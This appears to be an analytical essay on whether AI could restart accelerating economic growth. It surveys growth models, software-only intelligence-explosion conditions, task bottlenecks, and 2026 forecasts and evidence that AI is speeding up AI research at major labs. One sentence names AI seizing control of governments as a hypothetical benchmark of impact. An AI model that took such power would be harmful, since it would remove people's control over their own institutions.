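Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the scale effect B is 1, as Kremer claimed, when any B above 0 is enough for a singularity. Garfinkel called the criticism completely valid. His regressions give some evidence about whether B is above 0, but they don't settle it. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 contains both 0 and 0.43, which is one of Roodman's estimates. With data this poor, failing to find an acceleration before 1700 doesn't show that there was none.

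Roodman agreed that growth might best be seen as episodic, since his own equation had not predicted the growth of the nineteenth century, but he felt the lack of a simple theory in which jumps arise from the state of the economy. Taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that the beginnings of every growth mode, past and future, already existed two million years ago and have been growing unnoticed ever since. Garfinkel pointed to models that produce a single jump, for example when an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough, but such models don't predict a series of jumps.

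The economic historian Anton Howes added that every new technology raises output quickly at first and then less and less, as the tractor did until every farm had one. On this view, all growth comes in bursts, and it looks smooth when they are close together. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that in the distant past this amount changed only at certain points.

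### What turns on the answer

If growth has followed one steady law, a larger economy should grow faster, and growth should keep accelerating. The slow growth since 1980 would then be due to chance, which is hard to accept now that higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

If growth jumped only once, the past gives little reason to expect another jump. Growth might continue at its present rate, or slow as the most useful inventions run out. In Philippon's version, it slows by default, because adding a constant amount to a growing total produces a smaller and smaller percentage increase.

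Garfinkel thought that if growth had already jumped twice, a forecast from that record alone should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's series of jumps would also lead to a singularity if it continued. If the economy doubled every two weeks, ten doublings would take 20 weeks, and a growth mode 150 times faster would complete ten in less than a day. Hanson doubted that there could be many such modes before growth reached physical limits.

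If growth accelerates steadily, forty years without acceleration are evidence against further acceleration. They are much weaker evidence if growth accelerates in separate jumps, because a new growth mode is too small to affect total growth noticeably until just before it takes over. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040, and by 6% in 2041.

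Hanson suggests looking instead for something small that already grows at the economy's future rate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took about a century to double at that time, but later reached a similar pace. In 2000 he thought it suggestive that computer hardware was doubling every one or two years. But he also noted that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as they become limited by its size, and very rarely speed up the whole economy instead.

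## Could AI restart the feedback between ideas and growth?

For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people. If machines could do research, an economy could spend its output on more machines, and the feedback would resume without any change in birth rates.

### Turning money into researchers

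Paul Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200, 100 and 40. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and later ones took 20 or more. Christiano accepted that growth had been slowing for forty years, but he still expected acceleration to resume. He regarded both fast and slow periods as normal because about half of history, measured in doublings instead of years, belongs to periods of rapid acceleration.

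A reader objected that output had grown eightfold since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%, which seemed to have no precedent. The stall between the years 200 and 600 is a weak precedent because the economy barely grew in that period, so there was little reason for growth to speed up.

Christiano named AI, robotics, computing hardware and energy as technologies that fitted his forecast, but didn't explain how they would restart the acceleration. Scott Alexander offered an explanation in a 2019 Slate Star Codex post, and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Christiano. Alexander argued that before industrialization, more money eventually led to more inventors. Afterwards, the money went into machines instead, and "tractors can't invent things". With AI that does research, more money would again lead to more researchers, even if the AI were not much smarter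 than a person.

In a comment under the post, Alexander distinguished AI that can replace researchers from AI that only helps them. If one AI assistant doubles a scientist's progress, a second one won't triple it, so additional spending on assistants soon achieves little. The feedback loop requires machines that can replace researchers, because an economy can keep adding those.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a survey of the arguments for and against, describes a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines first take the jobs where their advantage is greatest and eventually do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40% in his example. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that growth could explode if machines took over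 all production and all research, but could stay modest with nearly everything automated if the few remaining tasks were essential.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, combined this theory with the long historical record. He argued that since the demographic transition, the feedback through machines and technology alone had been too weak to keep growth accelerating, and that AI able to replace workers would supply the missing part of the feedback. He defined "explosive" growth as GWP growth above 30% a year and concluded that it was plausible this century but far from certain. He also found stagnation plausible, because population growth is slowing.

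### If machines do all the work

Suppose that machines have replaced people in both production and research. Output is then

Y = A·K^β

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including the AI systems that do the thinking. If doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1. If the machines compete for something nobody can make more of, such as land, β is lower.

The economy spends a fixed share of output on new machines and another on research. Research follows Jones's equation, with spending R in place of the number of researchers:

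growth rate of A = g·R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Doubling R speeds up research until A has risen enough to cancel the effect, which happens when A is 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times as high. So doubling both the machines and the research budget eventually multiplies output by 2 to the power β + λ/(1−φ). Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, because each machine then has more output behind it to pay for the next one. The condition is

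β + λ/(1−φ) > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition and take the second term, 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. It is close to the one-third that follows from φ = −2. With β at 1, doubling machines and research multiplies output by about 2.5. The condition holds if β is above 0.68, meaning that doubling the machines alone raises output by at least 60%.

The condition fails while people still do much of the work, as it did in Roodman's example with a constant population. β is then roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts that share at 0.42 for American business in 2023. Adding 0.32 gives 0.74, so doubling machines and research raises output by only two-thirds. In this model, AI restarts the acceleration by raising β from about 0.4 to nearly 1, even if ideas become no easier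 to find.

The acceleration would still be gentler than the historical one. With β and λ at 1 and φ at −2, output has a scale effect of 0.25 in the equations, less than half of Roodman's 0.55. Each doubling would take 84% as long as the one before, compared with 68% in his fit. But growth would start at a faster rate than in the past, because factories can produce workers much faster than families can.

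Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that speed with a second model, in which technology doesn't improve at all. If c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job, and the economy saves a share s of its output, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put c at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough. But the brain figure is very uncertain, and the AI's software would have to be as efficient as the brain. The $15,000 also covers only computing and electricity, so work that needs a robot would cost more.

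Growth in this second model is very fast but doesn't accelerate, since machines multiply at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of the economic literature. They find that automating all production would be enough to raise growth sharply, and that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### If AI improves only software

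A much smaller loop could run inside a single AI company, without new factories or chips. A now stands for the level of software, measured by how little computing it takes to reach a given performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is therefore L = C·A, where C is the fixed number of chips. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation, which gives

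growth rate of A = g·C^λ·A^(λ−(1−φ))

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than 1−φ. The ratio r = λ/(1−φ) is usually called the returns to research effort. Doubling the effort eventually multiplies the software level by 2^r. If r is above 1, the software level more than doubles, so the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the last and progress slows.

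The same ratio was the second term in the condition for the whole economy. There, 0.32 was enough because spending on machines supplied the rest. Here the feedback has to come from software alone, so r must exceed 1. If software research were as difficult as research in the American economy at large, the loop would die out.

It seems to be easier. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The AI policy researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson likewise find, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become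 ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

If λ is 1, values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 correspond to scale effects of 0.17 to 0.47, again below Roodman's historical estimate. Software could still advance rapidly because its doubling time is already well under a year, compared with about two decades for the world economy.

However, estimates of r from past data may be too high. AI companies bought far more chips over the same years, which let their researchers run more and larger experiments. If those experiments account for part of the improvement in software, progress would slow once the number of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not end up in a product. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion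 is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't yet know whether experiments must grow that much, since small ones can sometimes predict what will work at a larger scale.

Part of the feedback loop is already running. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% in March.

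Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether this was enough. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. By their rough calculation, each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The gain per point has been rising, so they didn't rule out that it would reach 15% soon.

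### Adding the loops together

Software improvements don't have to drive the acceleration alone in practice, because better AI also earns money, which buys chips, data and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that help one another and share in a growing economy. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the feedback loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but growth would accelerate if economic loops added another 0.4.

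In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They set the model's parameters using recent trends in AI progress, so the result depends on those trends.

The loops also differ in reliability and speed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* rates the software loop as the least certain to sustain acceleration by itself, better chip design as more likely to, and chip production as the most likely. Improved software can be used almost immediately, but chip production, the most reliable loop, is also the slowest because it requires years of construction and manufacturing.

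### The tasks that stay slow

Jones and Tonetti explain why even very capable machines might change the economy slowly. They describe production as a long list of necessary tasks. The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't, as in a recipe with fixed proportions, while at σ = 1 or above no task is essential.

Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

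(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The table applies the formula to that value and two higher ones.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (a third of the economy) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

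At σ = 0.3 the gains are small, but they become much larger as tasks become easier to substitute. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on σ, which was estimated from an economy in which people still did most of the thinking.

The argument applies to research too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" in AI itself. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress then depends on other parts of the system, where AI may be less useful. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at the work that makes up most of the economy.

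Jones and Tonetti turned their account into a simulation in which automation leads to new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They ran it with two sets of values. In the first, machines improve as they have in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Actual American growth is about half that starting rate, so the economy is already behind this scenario.

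These figures come from a March 2026 draft and have probably changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post from July 2026, gives 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than Jones assumes.

The simulation also relies on uncertain historical measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at various dates. They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks of American business. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

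Growth could be explosive for a while even if some bottlenecks are permanent. In the table, automating all but 5% of the economy multiplies output by 3.6 when σ is 0.3. If that took fifty years, it would add 2.6% a year to growth. If it took five, it would add about 29% a year, and growth would then fall to the slow rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Such a surge is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. Much of this dispute is therefore about the speed of automation, which none of these models can derive from theory alone.

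### Experiments, energy and regulation

Some work takes time no matter who does it. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues note that even AI far superior to people would have to wait for scientific experiments and for suppliers of specialized materials. A vaccine that AI designed in a day would still need factories to make it and clinics to administer it. AI companies can avoid some of this delay in their own research by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

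Energy, land and minerals might also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth the shortage would still allow. By their own condition, a shortage stops the acceleration only if it pushes β below 0.68. But β needn't stay constant. If machines multiply a hundredfold and the supply of energy doesn't, supplying energy becomes one of the essential tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, and additional machines add less and less. The condition is a better guide to whether growth could start to accelerate than to how long the acceleration would last.

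Governments could also restrict the development or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, but think that preventing explosive growth would generally require lasting global cooperation, despite strong incentives to defect and the falling cost of training AI. It may not require that much cooperation. A country that requires a human doctor, judge or building inspector keeps those tasks slow without restricting AI research, and if most large economies had such rules, they would not need to coordinate them.

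Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments and find none decisive. They warn against confidence in either direction, because a forecast of explosive growth applies economic models far outside the conditions they were tested in.

### Does the infinity matter, and would there be warning signs?

In several of these models, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman noted that delays in the feedback would prevent this, and Ord's paper works out the conditions.

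AI systems improve in steps, since one system has to exist before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, and because each step adds a finite amount, the total stays finite however large the steps become. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth.

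A minimum generation time means that growth never becomes infinite, so the singularity has no date, but growth can still be extremely fast. For example, a quantity that squares itself every three months goes from 2 to 65,536 in a year.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that growth was about to accelerate. He reasoned that if machines were increasingly able to replace workers, productivity should grow faster and owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

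His data end before the current generation of AI. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income in American business was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. The recent rise is in the direction Nordhaus's test requires, but weaker competition between firms could also have caused it, and economic growth has not sped up.

Such tests may give little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy that eventually explodes and the one that eventually stagnates look the same for 75 years. If the loop begins in software, the earliest evidence should appear inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how fast their software improves and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public data on how much research spending goes to running AI systems.

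## How much do present forecasts of transformative AI rest on this history?

People who forecast transformative AI use the growth record mainly to define what they are forecasting and to argue that very fast growth is possible. They seldom use it to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

### Measured against farming and industry

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation that published Roodman's and Davidson's reports, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition covers any AI with effects that large, whether or not it thinks like a person. People who see past growth as a smooth acceleration and people who see it as separate jumps can both use the definition, because both accept that farming and industry mattered.

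Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same foundation, replaced the comparison with a growth rate in her draft report on AI timelines. As Davidson explains, she counts AI as transformative if it makes GWP grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Growth has risen tenfold before in Roodman's data, where it first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

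AI could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. AI that ended most infectious disease, or that took control of governments away from people, could matter as much as steam power even if GWP kept growing at 3% a year.

### "It has never happened before"

A common objection to forecasts of 30% annual growth is that no large economy has come near it. Even China, which was catching up with richer countries, averaged only 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed in 1400 and in 1900, because growth later rose above anything seen before.

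Karnofsky uses the record similarly in his "most important century" essays, which argue that AI able to automate science and technology could make this century the most important in history. Growth has been constant for only a recent part of the long record. This weakens the objection that such AI would break a long pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it should face a very high burden of proof.

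That is a good answer to someone who thinks faster growth is impossible, but it doesn't show how likely faster growth is. The growth rate rose tenfold twice in about 7,000 years, which suggests a roughly 3% chance of another such rise in any given century. The chance looks much higher if one counts doublings of output rather than years, as Christiano does, because nearly a third of all doublings since 10,000 BCE came after 1913. But the growth rate didn't rise tenfold during those recent doublings.

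Forecasts also depend on which part of the record people see. In the best survey Davidson found of experts on growth up to 2100, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The survey included growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the earlier acceleration, and it had no question about explosive growth.

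### One date and one probability

People occasionally derive a date from the historical growth record. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year. The median estimate was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is four years later.

Davidson didn't adopt 2043 as his own forecast, because in the model, higher output still leads to more people. The economy isn't following the model's path either. If GWP were on a smooth path to infinity in 2047, it would be growing by almost 9% a year in 2026, nearly three times the IMF's forecast of 3.1%.

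A simpler extrapolation is even less accurate. In Davidson's figures, the first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time had shrunk by the same proportion again, the third would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it then causes explosive growth (more than one in three).

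The first number draws on surveys of AI researchers, estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and an earlier report in which Davidson compared AI with past research efforts, so it has little to do with economic history. The second comes from growth models, which he trusts more because they also explain the acceleration before 1900. If better data showed that this acceleration never happened, and he halved the second number in response, his total would fall from 10% to 5%, which is still far above the chance that the growth experts' forecasts imply.

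### If the long acceleration isn't real

Karnofsky considered this possibility in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. His best guess, of which he was far from confident, was that the past data fit an accelerating pattern reasonably well, though ambiguously. He then discussed what he would have to give up if better data ruled the pattern out.

The projection that the economy is on course to become infinite this century would have to be dropped. He thought a projection based on Hanson's growth modes instead would still show a good chance of explosive growth within the century, though he acknowledged there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

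His theoretical argument would still hold, because most growth models predict explosive growth once machines do all the work, regardless of what happened in ancient times. The historical record only makes that prediction more believable. His reply about the burden of proof would also hold, since a history of separate jumps still shows that growth can change. He concluded that his claims would still look about right but that the arguments for them would be "some amount weaker".

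This is mostly convincing, but the note compares smooth acceleration only with a series of growth modes that includes two jumps. It doesn't discuss the single change around the industrial revolution that Garfinkel favoured. If there was only that one change, Karnofsky would have to rely almost entirely on the theory.

### Why most timelines start from AI itself

One can accept the theory and still think that growth data are almost no help in predicting when AI will matter. If growth accelerates again only once AI has automated enough research to affect the whole economy, it will stay slow until then, and GDP figures will look much the same whether that point is two years away or 50. On this view, rich countries' slower growth in recent decades is not evidence against an AI-driven acceleration, and faster growth in the more distant past does not help predict when it would happen.

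This seems right as an argument about timing. Roodman's equation has no term for what machines can do, so 1990 and 2026 differ in it only by the size of the economy.

Most timelines therefore start from measurements of AI, such as its scores on tests, the length of the tasks it can complete and the computing power used to train it. Cotra compared trends in computing with estimates of what the human brain needs, and put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at about 70%. Other forecasts come from asking AI researchers directly. In a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, the median answer for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2047. Roodman's median year for infinite output is also 2047, but this is a coincidence.

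More recent timelines are much shorter. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) cites an October 2026 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement, where AI develops its own successors, to begin within 3 to 12 months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of recent progress puts it less than a year away. Neither forecast depends on what happened to economic output before 1900.

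Forecasts based on AI data still carry the dangers of extrapolation. The doomsday equation was fitted to two thousand years of estimates and failed within about a decade, whereas the current trends in AI cover a few years. These forecasts also concern the pace of AI research, and forecasting its effect on GDP takes a further step.

### What economists and forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about that step directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

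Participants forecast the average annual growth of American GDP over two periods, the five years leading up to 2030 and the five leading up to 2050. They forecast each period twice, first allowing for all their uncertainty about AI and then assuming that AI makes "rapid" progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, robots can work in any home or factory, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The table gives each group's median forecast.

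| Group | To 2030, overall | To 2030, rapid AI progress | To 2050, overall | To 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. But their doubts about AI's abilities explain only a small part of their modest growth forecasts. If the economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by one percentage point. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from views of how soon it would arrive.

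No group's median growth forecast comes close to 30%. In the rapid scenario, the typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 2.3% to 9.3% among AI experts and 1% to 7% among economists, though some experts forecast growth well above 10%.

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, and they may not be typical. They also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026, though this matters less for the forecasts that already assume rapid progress.

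In written explanations of their forecasts, economists mentioned the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They also mentioned ageing populations, shortages of chips and energy, and the time it takes to build power plants. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

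Economists who reason this way rely on the growth record as much as Davidson does. They draw on the twentieth century, when growth at the frontier stayed near 2% despite very important inventions, while he draws on the past ten thousand years, over which growth rose a hundredfold. The modern data are far better and come from economies like today's, but no invention in that period could replace researchers and workers in general, as the rapid scenario assumes AI can. On that assumption, the economists seem to put too much weight on the last century in arriving at 3.5%.

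Forecasts built from economic models vary even more. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, which adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth in the long run. The OECD estimated, also in 2025, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Much of the gap arises because the low estimates are for AI that helps with a limited set of tasks.

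### Growth and productivity in late 2026

So far the economy looks the way the cautious forecasters expected. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3% in 2026, close to the survey's medians. According to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026), the IMF's overall view is that world growth is shifting toward countries that benefit from AI spending and away from those hurt by the war in the Middle East, rather than simply slowing or accelerating. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in April.

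AI's contribution to these figures is mostly spending on data centres and chips. 后歆桐 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, reports that the IMF sees AI as a boost to demand so far and considers it unclear whether this will lead to higher productivity. This matters because the feedback loop needs AI that produces more output, including more AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the data centre later proves useless.

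American productivity growth has picked up, but the timing doesn't clearly point to AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Quarterly figures vary too much to show whether AI is responsible. The 3.6% in the headline is an annualized rate for a single quarter, and productivity rose by 2.1% over the full year, slightly less than the average since 2019.

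Workers' share of output in American business fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus looked for such a fall as one sign of an approaching singularity, though it can have other causes.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence for acceleration is stronger inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

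Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

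Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People may overestimate such gains, and the model was too new to have affected most of the period METR measured. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that much of the gain in individual productivity doesn't speed up the whole project. METR saw no sign, however, of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

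OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly uneven progress. Between March and October, the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, and people remained central to the work.

Google DeepMind reached a more sceptical conclusion in its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, the company found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. DeepMind's own index of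 Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Six weeks later the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with the faster pace of its recent models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The two accounts can be reconciled, because he was using the term for AI that helps to build later models, which the October report also describes. DeepMind had also released newer models by then, and an index rising 30% faster is consistent with a real but modest speed-up that a few months of data can't confirm. The October report is still the better evidence because it includes measurements, while the account of the interview gives none.

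### Why GDP can stay ordinary while AI speeds up

An AI index and GDP measure different things. METR's estimate covers tasks specified well enough for a test to score, and it doesn't measure how much anyone would pay for the results. AI's proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026 are an extreme case. They were major achievements, but a theorem has no market price, so it adds almost nothing to GDP unless someone later builds a product on it.

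Better AI also has to reach the rest of the economy. A hospital or a builder must buy the system, reorganize its work and satisfy regulators, and the tasks AI can't yet do still limit the organization's output. Companies pay for chips and buildings long before they see a return. In the United States, much of that spending is on imported equipment, which GDP excludes, so the IMF expects imports to offset the boost from AI investment.

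AI's share of the economy also matters. Suppose that AI produces 0.5% of a country's output, that this amount doubles every year, and that the rest of the economy is unaffected. AI would add half a percentage point to growth in the first year and one point in the second, which is about the difference between an average year and a good one. By the fifth year it would add about seven points. The doubling might well stop before then, as customers ran out of uses or suppliers ran out of chips, but the GDP figures for the first two years would be the same whether it stopped or continued.
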